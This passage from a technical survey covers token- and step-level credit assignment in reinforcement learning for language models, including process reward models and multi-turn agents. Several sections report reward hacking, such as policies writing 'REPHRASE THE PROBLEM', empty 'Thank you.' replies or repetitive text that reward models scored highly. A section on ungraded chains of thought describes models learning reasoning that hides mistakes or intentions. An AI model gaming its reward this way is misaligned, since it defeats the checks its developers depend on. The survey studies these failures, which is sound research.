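OPPO, which Li and colleagues published in May 2026, keeps a running estimate of the chance of success and updates it after every token. It compares the probability of the token when a scoring model has seen the correct answer with its probability when the model has not. If w is the ratio of the two, the update is

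new odds of success = old odds × w.

A token raises the estimate if it becomes more likely when the model is given the answer, and the token's advantage is the change in the estimate. The policy can score its own responses with one extra forward pass, or a stronger model can score them.

Bayes' rule for odds requires dividing by the token's probability among failed responses. OPPO divides by its overall probability instead, because the failed responses are harder to model. In the pen problem, the chance of success after step 3 is 0.80, so the odds are 4. The policy writes "75" with probability 0.125, and "75" occurs in about 1.6% of successful continuations. Even with a perfect scoring model, w is 0.125, which lowers the odds to 0.5 and gives an estimated chance of success of 0.33, while the true value is 0.10. For "65", the estimate rises only to 0.82 instead of 0.90 (worked here).

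Multiplying the probability of success, rather than the odds, by w would give exactly 0.10 and 0.90 here. Li and colleagues also derive this form, but with an imperfect scoring model it can produce probabilities above 1, which the odds form cannot. A model that has seen the answer also only approximates a policy that is going to succeed. For example, it might favour stating the answer early.

The running changes should add up to the outcome minus the starting estimate. On 200 MATH-500 solutions, the discrepancy grew with response length. Before training, OPPO also makes each token's advantage match the sign of the response's outcome. The three correct lines in the failed pen solution can therefore get a smaller penalty than the mistake, but never a positive score.

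Li and colleagues report gains of up to 6.0 points on one competition benchmark and up to 5.2 on another over GRPO and two related methods. However, OPPO uses more information than the methods in the previous sections. GRPO's checker also has the correct answer, but it returns only whether the response matched. A stronger scoring model also adds its own mathematical knowledge.

### Following attention

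*How Does Reasoning Flow?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, June 2026) proposed FlowTracer, which weights tokens by how much information appears to pass through them. Attention weights measure how strongly a language model draws on each earlier token when it processes a later one. FlowTracer averages these weights over the middle layers and treats them as links in a network. It removes links that do not lead to the final answer, rescales the rest so that no flow is lost, and sends one unit of flow from the question to the answer. The policy update then gives more weight to the 40% of tokens with the most flow.

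Dong and colleagues tested whether high-flow tokens matter by blocking attention to 20% of the tokens in GSM8K solutions and letting Qwen3-4B-Base regenerate the rest. Blocking the highest-flow tokens changed the final answer in 45.9% of cases, compared with 29.5% for random tokens and 14.9% for the lowest-flow ones. The answer switched between correct and incorrect in 14.9%, 4.5% and 0.5% of cases, respectively.

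This is good evidence that the model relies on high-flow tokens, but not that those tokens deserve credit for the outcome. Many of them are punctuation marks, line breaks and repeated symbols. A line break that the policy writes 99.9% of the time has an advantage of almost zero, even if much of the later text depends on it, because the policy would almost always have written it anyway. The flow also gives only the size of a token's weight, while the sign still comes from the outcome of the whole response.

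### Was the computation equal?

Four of these methods use only right and wrong outcomes from the policy's own samples. The table shows what each method adds and how its computation compares with GRPO's, except for TreeRL, which is compared with ordinary separate sampling.

| Method | Information besides outcomes | Computation in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| VinePPO | none | equal training responses; continuations extra |
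| TreeRL | none | similar generated text; nearly twice the training responses |
| Segment Policy Optimization | none | equal running time in the main training curves |
| GRPO-λ | none | no noticeable difference in running time |
| OPPO | the correct answer, shown to a scoring model | one extra forward pass; more with a larger scorer |
| FlowTracer | the policy's attention weights | one extra forward pass; 2.2–4.5% more time |

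Segment Policy Optimization provides the strongest evidence that measuring credit can be worth the extra computation, though the mask may account for much of that result too. Other methods add so little computation that comparing them at the same number of training steps is nearly fair, but it is unclear whether their weights measure credit at all.

Poor reporting makes such comparisons harder across the field. Zhang's survey covers 69 papers published between January 2024 and July 2026, and includes a full-text audit of 42 methods. Zhang checked whether each audited paper matched computing budgets, reported its overhead and gave the uncertainty of its results, and found gaps in this reporting. Zhang declines to rank the methods because the published results come from different models, tasks and budgets. The 42 papers are not a random sample, so the audit cannot show how common these gaps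 are in the whole field.

### Noise from replaying a prefix

VinePPO and similar methods return a model to an earlier point by feeding the text back in as a new prompt. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) shows that this does not restore the model's exact internal state. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result depends on the order of the additions. That order depends on how the software groups requests and whether it processes a prefix all at once or one token at a time. The resulting differences in probability are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model picks and therefore the text that follows.

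Matteson selected tokens where the policy's two most likely options had similar probabilities, and estimated credit as the success rate with the chosen token minus the rate with the best alternative. He calculated each estimate three times with the same random seeds. The first two runs resumed from the model's stored internal state, and the third fed the text back into the model. With four continuations per option on GSM8K, the estimate's sign (positive, negative or zero) differed between the first two runs in 15.1% of cases and between the first and third in 33.8%. Across six configurations and three models, feeding the text back in raised the disagreement rate by 14 to 28 percentage points.

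Most of these changes were between zero and a small positive or negative value. Complete reversals made up at most 6.2% of cases, and the average error was indistinguishable from zero, so methods that average over many tokens are largely unaffected. Methods that select a few critical tokens are more affected. When Matteson selected tokens with an estimated effect of at least 0.5, the overlap between the re-fed and resumed selections was 0.68 (1 means identical sets), compared with 0.84 between two resumed runs.

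The sampling error from using few continuations is even larger. If two options were equally good and each succeeded half the time, two independent estimates of the difference between them, each using four continuations per option, would have different signs in 71% of the cases where at least one estimate was not zero (calculated here). Re-feeding makes a particular estimate hard to reproduce, but the new continuations are still nearly fair samples from the same policy, so four would be too few even if the exact state were restored.

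Rounding seems to be the whole cause. When Matteson repeated the main test with software that always adds numbers in the same order, all three runs agreed on all 395 tokens. He recommends either using such software or resuming from the stored state, and in both cases repeating a run to measure the remaining noise. The experiments cover one set of problems, one inference program and one type of GPU. Matteson discloses a conflict of interest, since he develops a tool for saving model states, but the fix he prefers is someone else's.

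## What do explicit process rewards add that outcome rewards cannot supply?

Explicit process rewards can penalise a wrong step in a solution that reaches the right answer. Outcome rewards discourage such a step only if it also leads to wrong answers elsewhere. But most experiments on training with process rewards measure final-answer accuracy, so they give little evidence on whether the reasoning itself improves.

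### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The pen solution that ends with the false line "75 ÷ 5 = 13" earns the full outcome reward, so its advantages add up to +0.40, as they would for a solution with no errors. The false last line gets +0.90, which outweighs the −0.70 for the error in step 4. Any other way of dividing the same total would also give more reward than penalty.

Outcome rewards don't penalize errors that still lead to the correct answer. A model that simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. The chance of success after this trick is the same as after dividing both numbers by 16, so neither method has an advantage. Outcome rewards discourage the trick only if training includes fractions on which it fails, such as 12/24, where crossing out the twos gives 1/4 instead of 1/2. Training on varied problems can therefore discourage some of the errors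 that step labels would mark.

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues found that training on outcomes alone produced about as many right final answers in grade-school mathematics as training on step labels, but getting the reasoning right took either step labels or a reward model that imitated them. Their best method made reasoning errors in 3.4% of solutions with right answers, compared with 14.0% for the best earlier work. Their reward model trained only on outcomes agreed more closely with the step labels than with its own training labels. On easy problems, recognising a valid step may be easier to learn than predicting the final answer.

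Flawed solutions with right answers are much more common on hard problems, as the ProcessBench annotations showed.

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao et al., 2025) describes a training run that collapsed because of bad solutions with right answers. The run trained Qwen2.5-7B with both a checker and a PRM, giving the process rewards double weight. Up to gradient step 360, wrong responses were longer and more repetitive than right ones, and training was stable. At step 361, the checker began to accept long, highly repetitive responses that ended in the right answer, and training collapsed by step 365. Filtering out such responses by giving them a reward of 0 helped little, because the policy produced kinds of repetition that the filter missed. The PRM missed them too, since its training data contained nothing similar.

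A process reward is only as reliable as the model that judges the steps. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a leading open PRM, accepted 69% of the wrong steps in PRMBench, a benchmark of step-level errors.

### Progress under a second policy

Setlur and colleagues reward each step for progress, the change it makes to the chance of success. They measure this change with a second policy μ, called the prover:

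A^μ(s, a) = Q^μ(s, a) − V^μ(s).

The update multiplies the gradient of each step by Q^π(s, a) + α · A^μ(s, a), where π is the policy being trained and α sets the weight of the progress term, A^μ(s, a).

The prover has to differ from the policy. If they were the same, the second term would repeat an advantage already in the outcome gradient, so the average update would be 1 + α times as large and point in the same direction. The prover also has to distinguish between steps. Very capable policies barely do this, as explained earlier, and very weak ones barely do either, because they fail from almost every prefix.

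One way to build a prover is to give the policy K attempts and count a success if any of them is right. If the policy succeeds with probability Q, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − Q)^K. The table uses invented success rates to show the progress under this prover for the slip in the pen problem and for a useful step on a hard problem.

| Step | Policy's chance of success | K = 1 | K = 4 | K = 32 |
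|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip in the pen problem | 0.80 → 0.10 | −0.70 | −0.65 | −0.03 |
| Useful step on a hard problem | 0.02 → 0.05 | +0.03 | +0.11 | +0.33 |

Increasing the number of attempts, K, makes a useful step on a hard problem easier to detect, but it makes a mistake on an easy problem almost impossible to detect. In Setlur and colleagues' search experiments, K = 4 worked best.

How progress enters the update also matters. If a trainer summed the progress from each step to the end of the response, as PRIME does with its token scores, the result would be the outcome minus the prover's value at that prefix. That value depends only on the prefix, so the average update would again be a larger copy of the outcome gradient (derived here). Setlur and colleagues use only the current step's progress, which does change the average update. It can also penalize a step that raises the policy's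 own chance of success. With α = 5, the setting for their smaller model, a step that raises the policy's chance of success by 0.10 but lowers the prover's by 0.05 gets 0.10 − 5 × 0.05 = −0.15.

Rewarding the prover's plain value Q^μ instead of its progress failed. The policy learned to begin every solution with the line "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". A strong prover still succeeds after that line, so the line has a high value even though it does nothing to solve the problem. In one published example, the model then answered that there are 104,005 ways to choose 4 people from 25, when there are 12,650. In theory, subtracting the prover's value before the step does not change the average update, so Setlur and colleagues attribute the benefit of progress to lower noise.

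When Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters were trained on MATH, progress rewards raised accuracy by more than 7 percentage points over outcome rewards alone. They also matched the accuracy of outcome rewards with about a sixth as much reinforcement learning. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both models, even though both soon became better than the prover at solving problems.

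The sixfold saving excludes the compute needed to train the model that predicts progress. That model's dataset had more than 300,000 prefixes with 20 continuations each, or at least 6 million continuations. The smaller model's reinforcement learning run used 10,000 batches of 32, or 320,000 responses (calculated here). Continuations are shorter than full responses, and a trained predictor can be reused, but the total saving in a single run is probably much smaller than sixfold, and there may be none.

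Progress rewards contain more outcome information than the policy's own rollouts because they include the results of attempts by another policy, the prover. They still cannot identify a logical error that does not lower the prover's chance of success. For example, the incorrect line "75 ÷ 5 = 13" would earn a positive progress reward because it completes a solution with the right answer.

### Why did DeepSeek drop process reward models?

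DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its reasoning model R1 lists PRMs among the company's unsuccessful attempts. According to DeepSeek, general reasoning has no clear division into steps, and it is hard to judge whether a step is correct because automatic labels may be poor and human labels do not scale. A learned PRM also leads to reward hacking, in which the policy finds text that scores well without solving the problem. Retraining the PRM to prevent this takes more computation and complicates training. DeepSeek found that PRMs were useful for ranking answers and guiding search, but that their benefit to large-scale reinforcement learning did not justify the extra computation.

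Cheng and colleagues, who developed PURE, attribute much of the reward hacking to crediting each step with its own score plus all later scores. PURE instead gives the lowest score in the response to every step up to and including the one that received it, and zero to every later step.

| Step | PRM score | Sum from this step on | PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A sensible plan | +0.8 | +0.6 | −0.5 |
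| 2. A wrong calculation | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| 3. A valid conclusion from it | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0 |

With the sum, the plan gets +0.6 even though the solution fails. A second planning step with the same score would raise the first step's total to +1.4, so the policy gains by planning longer and gains more by leaving out the calculation. With the minimum, extra planning leaves the first step at −0.5.

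In practice, PURE multiplies each score rᵢ by a weight proportional to exp(−rᵢ/T), with the weights adding up to 1, and then sums the weighted scores as usual. At the paper's setting of T = 0.1, the three scores become almost exactly 0, −0.5 and 0.

Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K's human labels and used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 MATH problems. When they summed the PRM's scores, the policy learned to write preliminary thoughts without solving the problem, and training collapsed at step 25. When they used the minimum score instead of the sum, training with the PRM alone remained stable for more than 200 steps and reached the accuracy of training on final answers in about 30% as many steps.

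Training with the PRM alone still failed. At around training step 270, the policy began to write empty or irrelevant responses, such as "Thank you." and "Happy Birthday.", which the PRM scored highly. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it cannot detect that the solution is missing. Adding a final-answer check for only a tenth of the problems prevented this failure. Outcome rewards therefore test whether the policy has done the task, which this PRM could not do.

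The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks at each run's best checkpoint.

| Model | Before training | Final answers only | PRM only | PRM, with answers for 10% of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

The combination did best on all three models, but the 5.0-point gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes almost entirely from AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. Without that benchmark, the gain is 0.6 points for this model but still above 3 points for the other two (calculated here).

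PURE's rule, which credits only the lowest-scoring step, can also give a better step less credit than a worse one. Suppose the first step scores +0.3. If the second scores +0.2, it is the lowest and gets +0.2. If it scores +0.9, the first step is the lowest and the second gets zero (our calculation). This happens only when all the scores are positive, so it affects solutions that the PRM already considers correct. Crediting a step with the change it makes to the lowest score so far would fix this, because the second step would then get −0.1 for scoring +0.2 and zero for scoring +0.9.

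PURE's experiments also confirm that a baseline can distort length, as the formula for PRIME suggested. Cheng and colleagues subtracted an average score at every step, which penalized responses with more steps more heavily, so the policy learned to put its whole solution into one very long step.

### Turning step scores into token rewards

A PRM scores whole steps, but the mistake in a step may be a single number. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, propose P2T, which estimates each token's contribution to its step's score as the change in that score when a neutral padding token replaces the original token. Measuring each change separately would require running the PRM once per token, so P2T approximates them all from the gradient of the score, using one forward and one backward pass.

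If the step's score is R and wᵢ is token i's share of the total influence in that step, ignoring signs, the token's reward is

R · (1 + 0.5 · wᵢ).

P2T adds this reward to the token's ordinary GRPO advantage. If the PRM gives the line "100 − 35 = 75" a score of −0.8 and "75" has 60% of the influence, that token's reward is −1.04, while a token with 5% gets −0.82. P2T does not add up the scores of later steps, a practice that Cheng and colleagues blame for reward hacking.

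Wu and colleagues compared GRPO with and without P2T on several models. The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with P2T |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 48.0% | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 26.4% | 35.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.4% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking mode | 66.7% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, non-thinking mode | 47.8% | 53.0% |

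P2T also raised the average score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which processes images as well as text, from 54.9% to 57.5% on five other benchmarks. It improved all 40 individual results. In a separate comparison on mathematics and programming, P2T averaged 40.7%, compared with 36.0% for PRIME and 33.5% for GRPO. However, P2T started with an already trained PRM in that comparison, while PRIME had to learn its scores from outcomes during training.

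For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, adding the step scores without dividing them among tokens raised accuracy from 48.0% to 50.6%, and dividing them raised it to 53.8%. The second gain is surprisingly large, because in a 50-token step the division increases the total reward by only 1%, and no single token's reward can grow by more than half (calculated here). Other details mattered about as much. Replacing tokens with an end-of-turn marker instead of padding reduced accuracy to 50.3%, and the weakest of three PRMs gave 50.0%. Repeated training runs would show how much of the 3.2-point gain is reliable.

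### Correcting a lenient judge

Agrawal and colleagues link the high acceptance rate of wrong steps to the training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of steps are correct but only 14.2% of solutions are correct throughout. A PRM trained to classify one step at a time can therefore do well by accepting most steps that look plausible.

PRISM trains the PRM on pairs of steps that follow the same prefix, using the loss −log σ(r₊ − r₋), where r₊ is the score of the better step and r₋ that of the worse one. PRM800K supplied about 26,000 pairs. To get more without new human labels, PRISM also treats a later step from the same solution as a wrong next step, which brings the total to about 220,000. The later step may be true but come too early, so these pairs train the PRM to judge order as well as correctness. Training moves from easy pairs to harder ones.

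On PRMBench, PRISM cut the share of wrong steps that the PRM accepted from 69.3% to 47.1%, while the share of correct steps that it rejected rose from 4.3% to 12.7%. Agrawal and colleagues argue that accepting wrong steps does more harm than rejecting correct ones, and support this with a result for best-of-N selection. If a judge accepts every right response and a fraction a of wrong ones, accuracy approaches p/(p + (1 − p)a) as N grows, where p is the policy's success rate. With p = 0.3 and a = 0.2, the limit is 68%. If the judge never accepts a wrong response, rejecting some right ones only increases the number of samples needed.

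When a judge both accepts wrong responses and rejects right ones, the rejections also lower the limit. If the judge in this example rejected half of the right responses, the limit would fall from 68% to 52% (calculated here from the paper's formula). The important quantity is the ratio of the acceptance rate for right responses to the rate for wrong ones. For individual steps, PRISM raised that ratio from about 1.4 to 1.9, so the trade-off looks worthwhile on PRMBench.

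The paper's other results are less clear. On ProcessBench, the average F1 fell from 73.0 before PRISM to 72.3 after its last round of training (calculated here, after correcting two columns that appear to be swapped). Both scores are far above the 45.6 of the best outcome-trained log-ratio model in the earlier comparison. When Agrawal and colleagues used the PRMs to train a Qwen2.5-1.5B policy with GRPO, PRISM raised accuracy from 31.2% to 42.5% on GSM8K and from 14.2% to 15.8% on MATH-500, but scores fell slightly on two of the other four benchmarks. They did not include a run with outcome rewards alone, so the experiment does not show whether either PRM improves on them.

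### New information or finer credit?

These methods change the information in the reward, the way training distributes it, or both.

| Method | Information beyond the policy's own outcomes | Distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Progress rewards | outcomes of another policy's attempts | one score per step |
| PURE | human step labels | one score for all steps up to the worst |
| P2T | an existing PRM's step scores | a different score for each token |
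| PRISM | human step labels, compared in pairs | unchanged |

PURE shows that step labels can help without fine-grained credit. It gives every step up to the worst one the same score, much as GRPO gives every token the same advantage. But a checker tests whether the final answer is right, while the lowest step score reflects whether every step is right. Suppose the checker gives two solutions a reward of 1 each. If the solution ending in "75 ÷ 5 = 13" had a lowest step score of −0.8, its total reward would be 0.2, while a sound solution with a lowest step score of +0.3 would get 1.3. The step labels account for this difference, even though each response gets only one combined score.

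P2T's breakdown comes closest to separating the effect of new information from that of credit for individual steps, but its first 2.6 points combine both. A control that gave every token in a response the average of its step scores would keep the PRM's information and remove the finer credit. Applying P2T to a reward model trained only on final answers would do the reverse. Yuan and colleagues' earlier experiment found no improvement from adding step labels, but it cannot settle the question because those labels came from final answers.

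None of the training comparisons in these four papers measures whether step labels reduce the share of correct-answer solutions that contain faulty reasoning, which is the benefit only step labels can provide. Measuring this would require people to grade solutions from policies trained with and without process rewards, as Uesato and colleagues did in 2022.

### Rewards on the chain of thought

OpenAI states in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that during training its graders do not see the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. This rules out rewarding or penalising individual reasoning steps for their content. It still allows GRPO and credit from sampled continuations, for which the checker needs to read only final answers. An implicit PRM is harder to classify because its labels come from final answers but its scores depend on the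 reasoning text.

The drawback of such a rule is that errors in the reasoning go unpenalised when the answer is right. The main argument for accepting this is that rewarding reasoning for looking correct could teach a model to write convincing reasoning that hides its mistakes or intentions, so people could no longer use it to detect problems. A PRM that accepts 69% of wrong steps makes this a practical concern. Developers who follow the rule can still use a PRM to score the solution the model presents as its answer.

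## What changes when a model acts over many turns?

A model that uses tools may take dozens of turns before it receives a reward, and much of the text in its context comes from the tools. Outcome rewards still give its choices the right credit on average, but the credit is noisier. Checking the credit by sampling continuations also becomes difficult, because it requires restoring a website or database to an earlier state.

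### One booking, one reward

Suppose an agent, a model that acts through tools, has to book the cheapest direct train from Leeds to London on Friday morning.

1. It searches, and the site returns a page of results.
2. It opens the 07:15, which turns out to involve a change.
3. It goes back to the results.
4. It opens the 08:15, which is direct and the cheapest.
5. It books a seat, and the site confirms.

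A program checks the booking and returns a reward of 1. GRPO gives all five turns the same advantage, including the wrong click in turn 2. If the last seat had sold between turns 4 and 5, the reward would have been 0 and all five turns would have received the same, lower advantage.

Real tasks are often much longer. In a survey, Zhang gives 5 to 20 turns for simulated housework and shopping, and 20 to more than 100 for SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs. One SWE-bench attempt can take 500,000 tokens. Zhang says at one point that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly 100 times worse over 100 turns, but later rejects any universal multiplier. The later statement is safer because the noise also depends on how uncertain the policy is at each choice.

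The policy did not write the site's replies, so trainers leave them out of the gradient. The replies still affect the outcome, as do facts the agent cannot see, such as the number of seats left.

The earlier proof that credit is right on average still holds, but the average over what follows now includes the site's replies and the hidden facts consistent with the text. The site's behaviour does not depend on the policy's parameters, so it adds no gradient (derived here). This average is the right credit given what the agent could see. Opening the 07:15 may have been the best choice given that information, even though it failed this time.

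Measuring the value of a single turn is harder. VinePPO's approach would require restoring the environment's state, including the seats, the basket and the login session, before sampling each set of continuations. The methods below avoid this by reusing attempts the policy has already made.

### Comparing actions from a repeated state

GiGPO, the method introduced in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025), uses the fact that agents often return to the same state. It collects several attempts at a task and finds every state that occurs more than once. It then compares the actions taken from that state by their discounted rewards, which shrink with each turn between the action and the reward. This gives each action a step advantage, which GiGPO adds to the usual advantage for the whole attempt.

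In the train example, the results page appears twice. Suppose a second attempt clicks "next page" there and never finds a suitable train. The comparison below, calculated for this report, uses a discount of 0.95 per turn and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| Action on the results page | Discounted reward | Step advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Open the 08:15 | 0.95 | +0.35 |
| Open the 07:15 | 0.86 | +0.25 |
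| Next page | 0 | −0.60 |

Feng and colleagues give a similar example from WebShop, a simulated online shop, and point out that the ranking is correct. But opening the wrong train, the 07:15, still gets a positive score because the agent recovered from the mistake. Without discounting, it would tie with opening the right one. More attempts would help if some of those that opened the 07:15 went on to fail.

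States repeat when all attempts start from the same situation and the environment has a limited number of pages or rooms. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, over 65% of states recurred throughout training. Early on, many repeats came from loops and invalid actions. Later, most groups of visits to the same state contained six to eight visits, because the eight attempts had become alike. A repeated state is useful only if the agent tried different actions there, so the 65% figure overstates the share of states that provide an informative comparison.

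Over three training runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, GiGPO without the division raised success from GRPO's 77.6% to 90.2% on ALFWorld and from 66.1% to 75.2% on WebShop. The extra calculations took about half a second of each six-minute iteration. If no state repeats, the step advantage is zero and the method reduces to GRPO.

It can be hard to tell whether two states are the same. *STAPO* (2026) uses exact matches for structured observations and a similarity measure for free text. Even an exact match can be misleading, and *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an ALFWorld task. The agent visits the same countertop twice with empty hands, but before the second visit it has found and moved a target object. Actions on the second visit are more likely to end in success because of that earlier progress,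 even if the actions themselves are no better.

MCGPO therefore also matches attempts on progress through a task checklist. Stricter matching leaves fewer comparisons, so the method uses a coarser description of the state when it lacks evidence for both actions. It raised average success by 0.5 to 1.5 points over a related baseline with Qwen2.5 models, and by 4.0 and 5.2 points on WebShop with two Qwen3 models. On WebShop, the checklist uses information from the program that scores purchases, so these gains do not come from final outcomes alone.

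### Scoring whole turns with an implicit PRM

A learned score does not require repeated states. iStar, the method in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, trains an implicit PRM alongside the agent:

1. The policy attempts each task several times. A checker or a judge model identifies better and worse attempts, which form pairs.
2. The PRM trains on these pairs with the DPO loss. Its reference model is a recent copy of the policy instead of PRIME's frozen one.
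3. Each turn's score is β times the log ratio for all the text the agent wrote in that turn, including its reasoning.
4. The method normalises the outcome rewards across attempts and, separately, the turn scores across all turns in the group. The advantage of a turn is its normalised outcome plus α times its normalised score, where α sets the weight of the second term.

Unlike PRIME, iStar does not add later turns' scores to a turn's own score, so differences between turns remain. Leaving them out also changes the average update, as it did for progress rewards, because a turn gets no credit or blame for the scores of later turns (derived here).

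The table shows average success over three training runs and the spread between runs. VisualSokoban is a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets.

| Method | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO, outcomes only | 77.4% ± 1.1 | 86.3% ± 0.6 |
| PRIME | 81.5% ± 1.8 | – |
| GiGPO | 84.1% ± 3.9 | 85.9% ± 2.6 |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5% ± 2.8 | 91.7% ± 1.2 |

If the spreads are standard deviations, iStar's lead on WebShop is about 2.6 standard errors over PRIME but less than one over GiGPO (calculated here). PRIME matched iStar early in training, then stalled and fluctuated sharply. The paper attributes this to noise from PRIME's token-level scores, but the two methods also differ in their loss, reference model and method of combining scores.

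An ablation with one run per variant separates some of these differences.

| Variant | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO, outcomes only | 76.6% | 85.9% |
| Step scores merged into the final reward | 81.3% | 88.3% |
| Token scores in place of turn scores | 82.0% | 89.1% |
| Full iStar | 89.1% | 93.0% |

The merged variant adds the step scores to the outcome reward before calculating advantages. If this produces one reward per attempt, as the description suggests, every turn gets the same advantage, and the variant is close to the control missing from the PRIME experiments. On WebShop, the learned score for the whole attempt would then account for 4.7 points of the 12.5-point gain, and the remaining 7.8 points would depend on giving turns different advantages.

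Scale could also explain part of that difference. Separate normalisation gives the turn scores a typical size of 1 before weighting, while small scores added to a reward of 0 or 1 might hardly affect it. The paper's explanation is that final success should gate the credit for individual turns, which adding two advantages does not do. By this report's calculation, if α is 1, a turn that scores two standard deviations above average in a failed attempt with an outcome advantage of −1 still gets a total advantage of +1.

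Because iStar needs only a ranking of attempts, it also works without a checker. In SOTOPIA, a set of simulated conversations, GPT-4o rates from 0 to 10 how well an agent achieves its social goal. With a Llama model on the hard scenarios, iStar raised GRPO's score from 7.92 to 8.06 when the model talked to itself and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. The paper reports these gains as 14% and 48%, but they are 0.14 and 0.48 points, or about 2% and 7%.

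Keeping the PRM up to date may matter for agents too. Xia and colleagues tested an implicit reward model that stayed fixed after training. On simulated science experiments, the attempts it selected scored 35.4 on average, compared with 48.5 for a single attempt.

### Using the text of the correct answer

*TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) scores each tool call by how much it helps a frozen copy of the policy, taken before training, predict the correct answer. After each call, the method gives this copy the text so far and calculates the average negative log probability it assigns to the tokens of the correct answer. The gap d is this average plus 0.1. A call that changes the gap from d to d′ receives a credit of log(d/d′), so halving the gap always gives a credit of about 0.69.

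Suppose the agent only has to find out when the cheapest direct train leaves, and the answer is 08:15. The gaps below are invented.

| Text so far ends with | Gap | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| the question | 4.0 | – |
| the search results | 2.0 | +0.69 |
| the page for the 07:15 | 2.2 | −0.10 |
| the results again | 2.2 | 0 |
| the page for the 08:15 | 0.5 | +1.48 |

These credits add up to log(4.0/0.5), or about 2.08, so extra calls that leave the gap unchanged get no credit. A search often helps only when the agent opens one of the results, so TRACE gives each call a weighted average of its own credit and that of the next two calls. In the example, this changes the credit for opening the 07:15 from −0.10 to +0.35 (calculated here), so the wrong click gets some credit for the later discovery. TRACE also adds a share of the outcome advantage to the last few calls, then combines these turn rewards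 with the ordinary GRPO advantage.

Besides the final outcome, TRACE uses the text of the correct answer and the frozen model's ability to recognise relevant evidence. If every attempt in a group fails, GRPO's advantages are all zero, but TRACE can still reward a search that found the right page. Its score measures how predictable the answer is from the text, not the policy's chance of success. For example, an agent might raise the score by guessing the answer in its own search query.

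Tao and colleagues compared the methods on four benchmarks of difficult search questions.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GiGPO | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.4 | 29.5 | 26.5 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16.7 | 32.5 | 29.7 | 38.1 |

GiGPO did worse than GRPO here, perhaps because agents write their own queries and rarely reach exactly the same state. In single runs with the smaller model on one benchmark, GRPO scored 30.0, rewards based on raw changes in log probability scored 32.4, and rewards based on the log ratio of gaps scored 35.5. Tao and colleagues limit their claims to tasks with short, known answers. A software bug can have many correct fixes, so the probability of one particular patch may be a poor measure of progress.

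### When do recorded attempts determine credit?

Zhang proves two results about measuring credit in such tasks. The first, mentioned earlier, is that restoring the full state and comparing two actions from it gives an unbiased estimate of the difference between them. Both runs must continue with the same policy, time limit, checker and rules for randomness. Using the same random numbers in both runs can reduce noise without biasing the estimate.

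For the train booking, this means restoring the site's database and session as well as the agent's text. Researchers may be able to do this in a simulated shop, but not on a live website, where customers keep buying seats.

The second result is that, without restoration or suitable assumptions, text, actions and outcomes may not determine even the sign of an action's credit. In Zhang's example, a hidden variable is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the action always equals it, and the reward is always 1. To illustrate, suppose a clerk learns by phone whether a card or a voucher will work for each booking and pays that way, using each for half the bookings. The log contains the payments, which all succeed, but not the phone calls, and two different worlds would produce this same log.

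| | Success if every booking used a card | Success if every booking used a voucher | Credit of card over voucher |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1: cards always work | 100% | 50% | +0.5 |
| World 2: vouchers always work | 50% | 100% | −0.5 |

A larger log would not help, because it never shows what would have happened with the other payment method.

This is consistent with the earlier result that outcome rewards give the right credit on average. In Zhang's example, the action depends on something missing from the log, whereas an agent in training samples its actions based only on the text it can see. If it paid by card half the time and by voucher half the time, we could soon tell from its success rates which world it was in (worked out here). For logged data, Zhang assumes that the choice does not depend on hidden factors given the recorded state, and that both actions occur. Random sampling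 by the policy satisfies both assumptions if the record includes everything the policy saw.

The problem can return when a method discards part of that record. At the ALFWorld countertop, the agent's recent history may influence both its next action and its chance of success, but a description of the countertop alone omits that history. The same could happen with logs from human workers, or from another model whose reasoning was not logged.

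A single written solution to a mathematics problem largely avoids this limit. The prompt and the tokens so far contain everything that affects the rest of the solution, apart from small rounding differences that can arise when software processes a prefix again. Researchers can therefore return to any prefix, try two different tokens and check the final answers as often as their compute allows. Zhang cautions that working with text does not guarantee these advantages. A solution that consults a live search engine partway through can lose them.
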